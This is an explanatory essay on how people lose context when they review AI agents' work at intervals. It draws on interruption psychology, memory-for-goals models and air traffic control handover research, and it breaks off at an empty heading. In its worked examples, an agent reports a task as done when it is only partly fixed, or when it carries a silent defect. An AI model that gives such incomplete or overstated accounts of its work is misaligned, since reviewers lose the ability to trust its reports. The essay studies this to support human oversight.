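# Occasional Human Review of AI Work and the Loss of Context Between Reviews

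## What occasional review of AI work is, and how common it has become

In occasional review, a person checks an AI agent's work at intervals and does other things in between. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person dictating each step. There is little opportunity to review a chatbot this way, because it usually answers while the user is still looking at the screen. An agent can work for minutes or hours, so the person responsible for the result often judges it after time away. Researchers studied such absences in interrupted office work, air traffic control and hospital medicine well before AI agents existed, and much of what we can say about reviewing agents still comes from their findings.

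### An hour away from a task

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to stop a billing program from sending some customers the same invoice twice. She describes the complaint, names two customers who wrote in, and leaves for an hour of meetings. When she returns, the agent reports in a short message that it has fixed the duplicates and that all tests pass.

She cannot judge the result from that message. She has to recall what she wanted, including things she never wrote down, such as the café chain that places two identical orders every Monday, one for each branch. She has to find out which files differ, whether the change is already live, and whether the agent left test invoices in the database. She also needs to know what the agent decided along the way. Suppose it decided that two invoices to the same customer for the same amount within 24 hours count as duplicates, and that the program should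 drop the later one. The café chain will then get one bill for two orders, and no test covers that case. Such an error is a silent defect, meaning no failed test, crash or warning reveals it.

The reviewer's context consists of the goal, the present state, the decisions taken and the open risks. Programmers also use "context" for something different, the text in an AI model's input. The agent's input may contain every detail of the hour while the engineer knows almost none of it. She catches up mainly by reading the trace, the record of the agent's plan, actions, screenshots and summaries that the software shows to a reviewer. The review interval, the gap between one human review and the next, is an hour here. One can also measure it by the amount of work the agent does, and a fast agent may do more in ten minutes than a slow one does in sixty.

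She is trying to regain what is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided it into three levels in an influential 1995 account: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. In the billing case, perceiving means seeing the changed files, the test results and the new 24-hour rule. Understanding means grasping that the rule cannot distinguish a repeated invoice from a repeated order. Projecting means foreseeing what will happen to the café chain on Monday, which the engineer in this case could fail to do even after reading every changed line.

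Calibration is the match between how confident a reviewer is and how often she is right. A reviewer who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred approvals is well calibrated if ninety are correct and overconfident if only seventy are. She can be well calibrated without being very accurate. If she knows she has lost track of the work and puts her chance of being right at 60%, she has a good reason to open the files before approving anything. But a row of passing tests can raise her confidence even though none of them checks the café's orders.

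The more an agent does and decides between reviews, the more context a returning person must rebuild. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports figures for both, based on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn. Anthropic also had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run).

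So the returning person has usually chosen the goal but not most of the means. The 30% of planning decisions that the person did not make may cause more trouble. The 24-hour rule is one of these, because it defines what counts as a duplicate and the engineer had no part in choosing it. Experts, who are best equipped to review the work, also have more of it to read. In sessions where the user appeared to be an expert, each instruction produced about 3,200 words of output, compared with roughly 600 for novices.

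### Who comes back, and to what

In the billing case, the same person returns, but she has forgotten some of the context she had an hour ago, so her difficulty is largely one of memory. She knows about the café chain but may not think of it.

Suppose instead that her meetings run late and a colleague takes over. This is a handoff, the transfer of responsibility for ongoing work from one person or agent to another. The colleague has no memory of the task, so he knows only what he learns from the trace, the original request and the engineer. He won't learn about the café chain unless she mentions it.

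Or the work may sit in a queue. The agent submits its change on Monday as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone should review before it joins a project, and nobody opens it until Thursday (some pull requests never get a review). By then, the rest of the project may have changed. If another engineer has rewritten the invoice code in the meantime, the tests that passed on Monday are only weak evidence that the agent's change still works.

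All of these can happen to one piece of work, which may wait three days and then go to someone new to it. The cases are still worth separating because evidence about one may not apply to another. An experiment on how quickly people forget a task is of little use for understanding a colleague who never knew it. The remedies also differ. A note to herself may be enough for the engineer, but the colleague needs written information about the café chain, and the stale pull request needs a fresh test run.

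### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports how long its agent, Claude Code, runs and how often people step in, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. It measures running time in turns. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

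It would therefore have been rare for an agent to work for the engineer's whole hour. An hour between her reviews may still have been common, because a turn ends when the agent stops, but a review interval lasts until the person comes back. The agent may have finished after four minutes, or stopped then to ask a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

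*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. The figure comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce. Anthropic's staff are hardly typical users, but if the figure is roughly right for other heavy users, the length of the gap between reviews depends more on when people are available than on how long the agent can work.

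People also let AI do more without approving each step as they gain experience. In the February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic reads these two rises as a change of method. A new user who approves each action beforehand rarely needs to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On that view, people who stop approving each step are still monitoring the work. A footnote to the same study gives less reassuring explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the shift may reflect the product's settings, which made manual approval the default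 for everyone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise in interventions slight and notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

The interruption rate doesn't show which of these readings is correct. By Anthropic's own classification, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with catching a mistake. Interrupting also requires being at the screen. A rate of 9% may well indicate that some experienced users watch closely, but it isn't evidence about users who are away, such as an engineer in a meeting.

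Another of Anthropic's measurements is closer to her situation. It covers actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface, which other businesses use to build their own products. A classifier found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both numbers are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise less on the tasks where an agent has the most decisions to make.

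How long an agent works between reviews is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Anthropic increased Claude Code's default autonomy on several plans from August 14, 2026. New sessions on those plans no longer begin with approval prompts, and an automated check screens the agent's actions instead (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The February approval rates predate this change. The same announcement mentions the company Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and have pull requests ready for review by morning.

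### Later figures

By mid-2026 people were giving agents bigger jobs and, in some places, many jobs at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more; in May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated those hours from the requests, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating the estimates as directional rather than exact. An agent may need far less time than a person to do the same work.

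Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026, and that employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. That total combines the hours of agents running at the same time. It is equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock, so much of that work must have gone on with nobody watching.

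Few people outside OpenAI work like this. About 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week studied, whereas roughly two thirds of outside users never had two turns overlap. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that more than 60% of all users run several tasks at once at some point in the day. The paper's figure of roughly one third for outside users is safer because the paper defines overlap more clearly, counting only turns in separate threads that overlap for more than 30 seconds. Axios also put Codex's weekly users at more than 5 million, so even a minority of them is a large number of people.

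In Anthropic's workforce study, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents in this way rose from 10% to 22%. These employees can no longer realistically read everything, so they have to choose what to look at and when.

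Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design each high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments postponed this requirement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

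### What an absence can affect

The most immediate question for the engineer is situation awareness, meaning whether she can rebuild enough context in the few minutes she gives to the review to foresee the café chain's missing bill. Calibration matters because she can open the trace or ask a colleague if she knows she has lost context, but she will approve the change if she has lost it and still feels sure. Changes in skill take longer to appear. After a year of approving billing fixes that she no longer writes, she may be less able to spot a bad rule even with a whole afternoon to look for one, and no single review would reveal the decline.

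## How a reviewer's memory of a task fades between reviews

The engineer knew about the café chain when she left for her meetings, but an hour later she may read that the duplicates are gone and approve the change without thinking of the chain. Psychologists have studied lapses like this mostly by interrupting people during small computer tasks and timing how long they take to resume. Much of that work is based on a theory in *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002).

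Altmann and Trafton define a goal as an intention to do something or to bring about some state of the world. Earlier theories often kept goals in a special memory store, a "stack" that returned the last unfinished goal intact once a person had dealt with any goals added after it. If people had such a stack, the engineer could return from an hour of meetings with the original goal intact. Altmann and Trafton argued that researchers first used the stack as a simplification, so that they could study problem solving without a full theory of memory, and that later psychologists mistook it for a fact about the mind. In Altmann and Trafton's own model, goals are ordinary memories, which fade and interfere with each other.

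### The memory-for-goals model

Each goal has a level of activation, which rises when the person calls the goal to mind and falls while she thinks of other things. When she asks herself what she was doing, she gets whichever goal is most active at that moment. Altmann and Trafton took their equation for activation from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking, and simplified it to

m = ln(n / √T)

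where m is the activation, n is the number of times she has called the goal to mind, and T is the goal's age in seconds.

Suppose the engineer has thought of the café chain ten times, starting 100 seconds ago. √T is 10, the ratio is 1, and the activation is ln 1, or 0. Altmann and Trafton treat zero as the threshold below which a goal won't come to mind without help, so she is about to lose the café chain after less than two minutes. If she doesn't think of it again, then 10,000 seconds (about two and three-quarter hours) after she first thought of it, √T is 100, the ratio is 0.1, and the activation is about −2.3. On this formula, a goal's activation stays above zero for n² seconds, so she would have to think of the chain 60 times for it to last an hour.

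Altmann and Trafton assume that someone concentrating on a goal can sample it every tenth of a second, so 60 uses would take only six seconds. Six seconds of concentration seems unlikely to keep a goal in memory for an hour, and the formula was never meant to cover that long. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) noted that the formula seems to work for up to a few tens of seconds and that the full ACT-R equation may work better after that.

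The short formula assumes that uses of the goal are spread evenly over its whole life, but the engineer's uses all come before she leaves. The full equation adds up one divided by the square root of each use's age, then takes the logarithm of the sum. If her ten uses come ten seconds apart at the start, activation falls by about 2.8 between the 100th second and the 10,000th under the full equation, compared with 2.3 under the short formula. The short formula therefore understates how much someone forgets when they go away and think about something else.

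Activation also falls fastest at the start. Under the short formula, it drops by about 0.35 each time the goal's age doubles, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Staying away for two hours instead of one should therefore make little difference to the engineer's own memory of the goal.

Her faded goal also competes with goals she picked up in the meetings, such as answering a question about next year's budget. These are newer and more active than the billing task. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. Activation also fluctuates randomly from moment to moment, so a goal only slightly stronger than its competitors will sometimes lose to one of them. Someone with five agents running has five similar goals, each competing with the other four.

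A reviewer can't prevent this fading by rehearsing everything. Altmann and Trafton tested their memory model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and must often put off one move until they have made several others. New goals arose about every seven seconds. In the model, the best rehearsal time was one or two seconds per goal, because goals that people rehearse for longer interfere with later ones. People spent about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that needed planning, which roughly fits the model, since that time also included working out the next goal.

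A suspended goal is usually weaker than the goals that came after it. In the model, it can come back only with the help of a cue, which is something linked to the goal that adds to its activation. The person must have thought of the cue and the goal together before she left, and must encounter the cue again when she returns. A cue can be an object on the screen or a thought, and it works better if it is linked to few other goals.

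The complaint emails might remind the engineer of the café chain if she had them open while she was thinking about it. The agent's closing message is less likely to remind her. It did not exist when she left, so she can't have linked it to the chain, although it might mention something she had linked to it. "All tests pass" is an especially poor cue because she reads the same words at the end of nearly every task.

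The model may also explain why people leave the original in the photocopier or drive off without replacing the fuel cap. While someone is filling the tank, the goal of getting fuel keeps the smaller goal of replacing the cap active, and that support disappears once the tank is full. Similarly, when an agent reports that it has fixed the duplicates, the engineer could forget what they meant to do afterwards, such as checking the database for leftover test invoices. This is an extrapolation from the model, but it is worrying because agents usually get in touch just when the main goal appears to be complete.

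### Interruptions lasting seconds

Researchers measure how hard it is to resume a task mainly by the resumption lag, the time between coming back to the task and taking the first useful action. In the laboratory that action is usually a click. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments in which students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the computer hid the recorder and made them follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse.

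In the first experiment, 12 students had interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first click after returning, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without interruptions. Each additional second away added about 0.03 seconds to this delay.

The second experiment, with another 12 students, extended the interruptions to up to 58 seconds. The lag rose along a logarithmic curve, as the model predicts, and began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. The fitted curve gives a lag of about 1.2 seconds after a three-second interruption and about 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. Mistakes also increased, with 2% of first clicks departing from the student's usual order of steps after three-second interruptions and 10% after interruptions of 38 or 58 seconds. Monk and colleagues excluded those clicks from the timings, so the lags cover only the cases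 where students resumed correctly.

Several earlier studies found that the length of an interruption made no difference. Monk and colleagues blame coarse measures, such as the time for a whole task, and interruptions so long that the effect of length had already leveled off. One of those studies used interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that length matters mainly for interruptions far shorter than most gaps between reviews of an agent's work.

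Monk and colleagues then varied what people did while away from the task. A third group of 36 students looked at a blank screen, followed the aeroplane, or listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively. Each additional second away added more than three times as much to the lag with the letters as with the blank screen, presumably because the students couldn't rehearse the recorder task while holding letters in mind.

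Even when people had only a blank screen and nothing to do, the lag grew with the length of the interruption. In *A Process-Model Account of Task Interruption and Resumption*, Salvucci, Monk and Trafton simulated five ways people might rehearse and compared the results with this experiment. The best match was a simulation in which people rehearsed briefly at the start of the interruption and then stopped, though the researchers didn't consider the evidence conclusive. An engineer in a meeting has more to think about than someone facing a blank screen, so she is unlikely to keep the billing task fresh in her mind for the whole hour.

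Short interruptions can also make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had people repeat a fixed sequence of seven steps, each with its own small decision. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people then went to the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Mistakes within a step did not become more common, so people were still paying attention but had lost track of where they were.

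This result applies to reviewing more directly than most because it doesn't depend on a long absence. Suppose the engineer is working through the changed files, the tests and the database when a colleague messages her. She replies in five seconds, then goes back to the wrong item on her list. If she skips the database, nothing on the screen will show the omission.

### Preparing to leave

If people need a cue to remember a goal, a few seconds' warning before an interruption should help, because they can use the time to link the goal to something they will see again. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who planned tank missions on a computer and had to stop 30 times, for about 30 seconds each time. Eight got a warning eight seconds before each interruption, and in those eight seconds they could look at the screen but not act. The other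 nine got no warning. Everyone talked aloud throughout.

Judging by what they said, people who were warned of an interruption prepared to resume the task before or during 13.5 of the 30 interruptions on average, compared with 3.1 for people who were not warned. They mostly prepared by thinking about what to do next ("adjust the munitions", for instance) rather than what they had just been doing. The warned group resumed faster in the first 20-minute session, but by the second there was no reliable difference because the unwarned group had improved. The warning also took more time than it saved, since it added eight seconds of waiting and made resuming about four seconds faster at best.

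An engineer who delegates a task can take as long as she likes to prepare before she leaves, unlike the people in the experiment. She may also have more to gain from preparing, since a minute spent writing down the café chain could prevent a missing bill. Programmers seem to know that preparing helps. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes to resume work. But the engineer's notes can only cover what she knows when she leaves, so they can't include the 24-hour rule, which the agent adopts later.

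### Returning to a changed screen

The cue also has to be there when the person comes back. Hodgetts and Jones tested this in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006) with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move coloured disks between pegs to match a target picture. Participants planned a six-move solution, and after the third move a short questionnaire about their mood covered the screen. In one experiment, the next move took 2.85 seconds without an interruption and 4.83 seconds after one. When the disks changed colour during the interruption, it took 5.69 seconds.

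The colours had changed in the target picture as well, so the correct move was the same as before. People were slower only because the screen no longer matched what they remembered. In a follow-up, new colours on the disks slowed people by about 0.9 seconds, but new colours on the pegs, which are irrelevant to the solution, did not slow them. In the last experiment, a three-second pause before the questionnaire helped people resume, but only if the disks kept their colours. The memory-for-goals model predicts this, since a link to a cue is useless once the cue has gone. Hodgetts and Jones acknowledge that people who saw new colours may instead have been slower because they checked the target picture before they moved.

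An agent changes more than colours. It may rename the function the engineer was reading, split a file in two or delete the line that first made her think of the café chain. It also changes the solution, which Hodgetts and Jones deliberately kept the same, so their participants could trust their plan once they remembered it. The engineer might remember her plan perfectly but find that it no longer fits the code, and remembering it quickly would then only lead her to make mistakes sooner.

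### Working days

If we extend Monk and colleagues' fitted curve to an hour-long interruption, it gives a resumption lag of 2.6 seconds, which is too short for any engineer to get back into an hour's work. Monk and colleagues drew no conclusions about interruptions longer than one minute, and their students only had to remember which button came next. A person returning to real work has to find out a great deal that they never held in memory all at once.

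In 2009, Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* analysed 9,899 recorded sessions of real work by 85 programmers. A new session began after at least 15 minutes without activity in the programming software. Instead of resumption lag, they measured "edit lag", the time from the start of a session to the first change in the code. They dropped sessions shorter than a minute, and 5,175 of the rest contained at least one edit.

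Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of these sessions, and in about 30% they took more than half an hour. Most looked around the code before editing. In more detailed records of 1,213 sessions from 12 programmers at one company, only 7.5% of sessions began with an edit that needed no visit to another part of the code. In 17%, the programmer eventually resumed in the method (a named block of code) they had edited last. About a third of those sessions had an edit within a minute, compared with 16% of sessions in which the programmer went elsewhere first.

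We can't attribute all of this time to forgetting, because Parnin and Rugaber did not know why each break happened. A programmer might have finished one task and started another, or spent the break reading about the problem in a web browser. Parnin and Rugaber suspect that many of the longest lags were spent debugging, which takes a lot of reading even with a good memory. They also did not compare the lags with how long the same programmers would have read before an edit without a break. Still, the figures show that people returning to code usually spend minutes reading before they change anything, and most of these people had been working on the code themselves.

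Reviewers may not take those minutes to catch up. A programmer who has forgotten where she was has to work it out before she can make a sensible edit, but a reviewer can approve a change immediately without understanding it. If the engineer's resumption lag were measured by her first click, a lag of two seconds would look excellent even if she had clicked "approve" without understanding the change. A short lag is a good sign only if the first action is useful, which is hard to tell in a review from the action alone.

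People who lose time to interruptions may also hurry to make it up. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. It made no difference whether the interruption was related to the task. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, instead reported slower work and no effect on stress or pressure. Given these conflicting results, it would be rash to assume that interruptions generally make people faster or more stressed.

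If reviewers do hurry, though, Mark and colleagues' finding that quality did not suffer may not apply to them. The participants in that study produced their own work, and anyone could check its quality afterwards. A reviewer saves time mainly by reading less of the trace, and a review that missed a silent defect looks fine until the defect causes damage.

### What the reviewer never knew

In nearly all of these experiments, the task did not change during the interruption, and the person returning to it had been doing it themselves. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, point out that interruption is a built-in part of working with agents, and that the work changes while the person is away. In their example, someone wants a worksheet to keep its line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF. She gives the job to an agent and goes to a meeting. When she comes back after an hour,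 the agent describes the job as finished, although it has fixed only the preview. She needs to remember that she asked for both, and she also needs to find out that the export is still broken, which she can't remember because she never knew it.

The billing case has the same two parts. The engineer knew about the café chain and may have forgotten it, so the memory-for-goals model applies. She never knew the 24-hour rule, because the agent made it up while she was in a meeting. No cue can remind her of it, so she has to learn it by reading the trace or the code.

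She might not have understood the rule much better if she had stayed and watched. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied route decisions in a simulated driving task. Some people decided alone, some shared the decision to various degrees with an expert system, a program that recommends what to do, and some only watched the program decide. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone.

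People who had watched the fully automated program took longer to decide after it failed than people who had decided for themselves. They had noticed the basic information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. These people had been at the screen the whole time, so absence can't explain their poor understanding. They may also have forgotten some things faster because they had thought about them less, but the simpler explanation is that they never worked those things out.

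A person who reads an agent's trace afterward is in a similar position to the people who watched. The engineer can read that two invoices for the same amount within 24 hours count as duplicates, and repeat the rule correctly, without asking herself which customers place two equal orders in a day. If she had written the rule, she would probably have had to think about where to set the limit, and she might have thought of the café chain. Since agents make most of the execution decisions, their finished work usually contains a lot that the reviewer has not worked out for herself.

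We should be careful with the comparison, because choosing a route is a small decision and the people in the experiment could not go back over a record at their own pace. A reviewer with a free afternoon can work through the agent's reasoning, question it and try the alternatives, which makes her reading active again. That takes much longer than skimming a summary, and someone who delegated the task to save time has a reason not to do it.

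The difference between forgetting and never knowing also matters when reviews are further apart. Memory for the original goal fades quickly and then levels off, so the second hour away should do less harm than the first. But the amount the engineer has never known grows with the work the agent does, and need not level off. If the agent finishes in four minutes and then waits, the remaining 56 minutes add nothing new for her to learn. If it works through a second hour and makes another forty decisions, she has forty more things to find out, and the flattening curve from the interruption experiments doesn't describe that growth. The effort of catching up at each review, which matters for deciding how often to check, therefore depends on how much the agent has done as well as how much time has passed.

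Someone can foresee the missing bill only if they have both the rule and the café chain in mind. An engineer who remembers the chain but hasn't read the rule has no reason to worry, and neither does a colleague who has read the rule but never heard of the chain. With luck, reading the rule will remind the engineer of the chain, if she used to think of it as the customer with two identical orders, but it can't remind the colleague of a customer they never knew about.

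Hapuarachchi and Edwards have proposed an experiment that could separately measure whether returning reviewers know a task's goal and whether they understand what has changed. Participants would leave several small projects with agents and come back after a short break and again the next day, to find that an agent had asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. A return would count as correct only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give a suitable next instruction. Stating the goal depends on memory or a record of the request, while explaining the change depends on what the person has learned since coming back. As of November 2026, they had not yet run the study.

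## Taking over a moving situation in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers routinely pick up work that is already under way, find out what has changed and decide what to do next, which is what Hapuarachchi and Edwards want to test. A radar controller looks after the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, until a colleague takes over. The aircraft keep moving during the changeover, so an incoming controller who has misunderstood the traffic may find out within minutes.

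Controllers' mistakes also leave a record. Aircraft flying between airports typically have to stay five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, called it an operational error when a controller's action or inaction let two aircraft get closer than the rules allowed. Few of these errors were near-collisions. *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) sorted 1,293 of them by severity, and only 15 left the aircraft with less than 34% of the required separation.

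### What a controller has to know

Controllers talk about "having the picture". For *Integrated Task and Job Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers*, Kallus, Van Damme and Dittmann (1999) interviewed and observed 36 controllers at five European centres to study what this involves. They distinguish a controller's mental model, lasting knowledge of the sector, from the mental picture, a snapshot of current traffic that needs constant updating. A controller coming back from a break still has the model but needs a new picture. Similarly, the engineer returning from her meetings knows how the billing program works but not what state it is in.

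The picture also includes where controllers predict each aircraft will be. They compare these predictions with the radar and adjust their plan for the sector. Much of that plan is invisible to anyone else. For example, the previous controller may plan to turn an aircraft in the next ten minutes to keep it clear of another, but the radar shows only an aircraft flying straight.

### The four steps of a takeover

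The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides a takeover into four steps. In the preview step, the incoming controller reads the posted information about equipment and conditions, watches the traffic and listens to the radio while the outgoing controller keeps working. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller describes also noting the mood of the room, such as whether colleagues are leaning back and chatting or hunched over their screens.

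The verbal briefing comes next, and the facility records it. It covers things a newcomer could easily miss, including aircraft that have permission to take off but aren't yet airborne, agreements with neighbouring controllers and unusual requests. The newcomer asks questions until the situation is clear. Both controllers are equally responsible for making the briefing complete and accurate.

The newcomer then states that they have taken over, and the outgoing controller records the time, so responsibility passes at a definite moment. Finally, the outgoing controller reviews the checklist and notes for anything left out, and watches to see whether the newcomer needs help. This watch usually lasts less than 30 seconds, according to *En Route Operational Errors*, a study for the FAA by Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008).

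The procedure warns of "major problems" when people rely heavily on memory without routines or reminders, and it tells both controllers not to rush. An amendment described in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes* also requires them to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

### A feel for the traffic

A controller taking over a position can hear a complete briefing without understanding it. After an error, FAA investigators listened to the recording to check whether the controllers had used a checklist and covered everything, but they could not directly check whether the incoming controller had understood the situation. Bailey and colleagues therefore adapted a flowchart from Kallus and colleagues to describe the mental process of taking over.

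In the flowchart, the newcomer starts by recalling how the sector usually looks in the current conditions. They scan the radar and the flight records, hear the briefing, form a picture of the traffic and work out what the previous controller was planning. They then run that plan forward in their head to look for conflicts. If they find none, they develop their own plan and take over once they feel comfortable. In the European original, a newcomer who finds a conflict normally adopts the previous plan, takes over, and switches to their own way of working when there is time.

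The FAA version adds a shortcut called the "bypass route", in which the incoming controller relies on a feel for the traffic from earlier stints in the same sector instead of working out the previous controller's plan. This may work on a normal afternoon, but the incoming controller may miss, for example, that the previous one has left two aircraft on courses that are safe only if somebody turns one of them in eight minutes.

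Kallus and colleagues' flowchart for taking over a position does not include this shortcut. Bailey and colleagues present their version as an idealised aid to thinking, so the shortcut is a plausible explanation of how takeovers fail, but they did not observe it.

*Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (Fassert and Bezzina, 2007), written for the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a French controller who took over from an old friend and noticed a conflict. He assumed his friend had dealt with it and didn't like to ask. In a Portuguese case, two controllers chatted about football while handing over only two aircraft. The newcomer asked no questions, perhaps because the other man had once been his instructor. One aircraft had changed course to avoid bad weather and the other never reached its assigned height, so the newcomer had to give an emergency instruction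 to separate them seconds after taking over.

### Errors soon after a takeover

Errors seem to cluster early in a controller's stint. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis in which Lowry and colleagues found that about 15 to 18% of all errors occurred in each of the first three ten-minute periods after a change of controller, or roughly half in the first half hour. The pattern was similar in airport towers and in the radar rooms that handle aircraft near airports and between them. In the late 1990s, the UK air traffic service NATS found that a disproportionate number of incidents happened within ten minutes of a handover.

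*A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) covered 154 documents from 1960 to 2005. It found that many errors came in the first 20 minutes after a controller took over, but that investigators had attributed only a small percentage of errors to relief briefings.

To explain the early cluster, Bailey and colleagues examined 1,965 errors from June 2001 to June 2004 at centres that control aircraft between airports. Investigators had marked the briefing as a cause in 455 of them. These 455 errors were distributed over time similarly to errors in general. If bad briefings had produced the early cluster, the briefing errors should have been more concentrated in the first few minutes. About 21% of them came in the first ten minutes, but 14% came between 30 and 40 minutes, long after the incoming controller should have understood the traffic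 situation.

Failures of situation awareness were also no more common in the briefing errors than in errors overall. In 70% of the briefing errors and 70% of all 1,965 errors, investigators recorded that the controller had failed to notice, understand or project something on the radar.

These records are too poor to rule out the briefing as a cause. Only 30 of the 455 reports specified what had gone wrong with the briefing. Eight experienced controllers then read the written accounts and raised the number of cases with any such detail to 37. FAA staff told Bailey and colleagues that investigators often reported any departure from procedure, such as an unused checklist, even if it had nothing to do with the error. Controllers who expected punishment also had little reason to explain what they had been thinking.

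The 37 better-documented cases look more like the result of bad takeovers. Slightly more than half occurred in the first ten minutes. In that period, the reports listed nine cases where a newcomer failed to use information from the briefing and five where the briefing was incomplete. In the next ten minutes, there were two such failures and four incomplete briefings. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that some newcomers had been told what they needed to know.

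Controllers failed to predict what the aircraft would do next in 18 of the 24 cases with the fullest analysis. They failed to understand the display in 14 and to notice something on it in 12 (one case could involve all three). In one of the 24 cases, two aircraft came too close 11 minutes after a takeover, although the briefing had contained the relevant information. Bailey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the controller had forgotten the information or had never thought through what it meant. They point out that efforts to improve memory would be unlikely to help if the controller had never thought it through.

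### Replacing a colleague or helping one

The written accounts also covered two kinds of takeover. In a replacement, a controller hands over the work and stops, usually for a break. In what Bailey and colleagues call assistance, a controller with too much traffic keeps working while someone else takes some of the tasks or part of the airspace.

Replacements were more common in light traffic, and none of the accounts mentioned outside pressure to hurry. Assistance was often rushed because the traffic was quickly becoming more than one person could handle safely. Typically the controller had asked for help too late, or the supervisor had been slow to provide it.

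Of the 74 accounts that mentioned a briefing, 61 involved one controller replacing another and 13 involved a controller arriving to assist. The error came in the first ten minutes in 27 of the replacement cases but only two of the assistance cases. The low assistance figure is weak evidence that rushed takeovers are safe at first, because the records measure time from when the controller mainly responsible for the error signed on. In an assistance case, that may be the controller who was already there, so an error 30 minutes into their stint could have come one minute after the helper arrived.

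### The exposure problem

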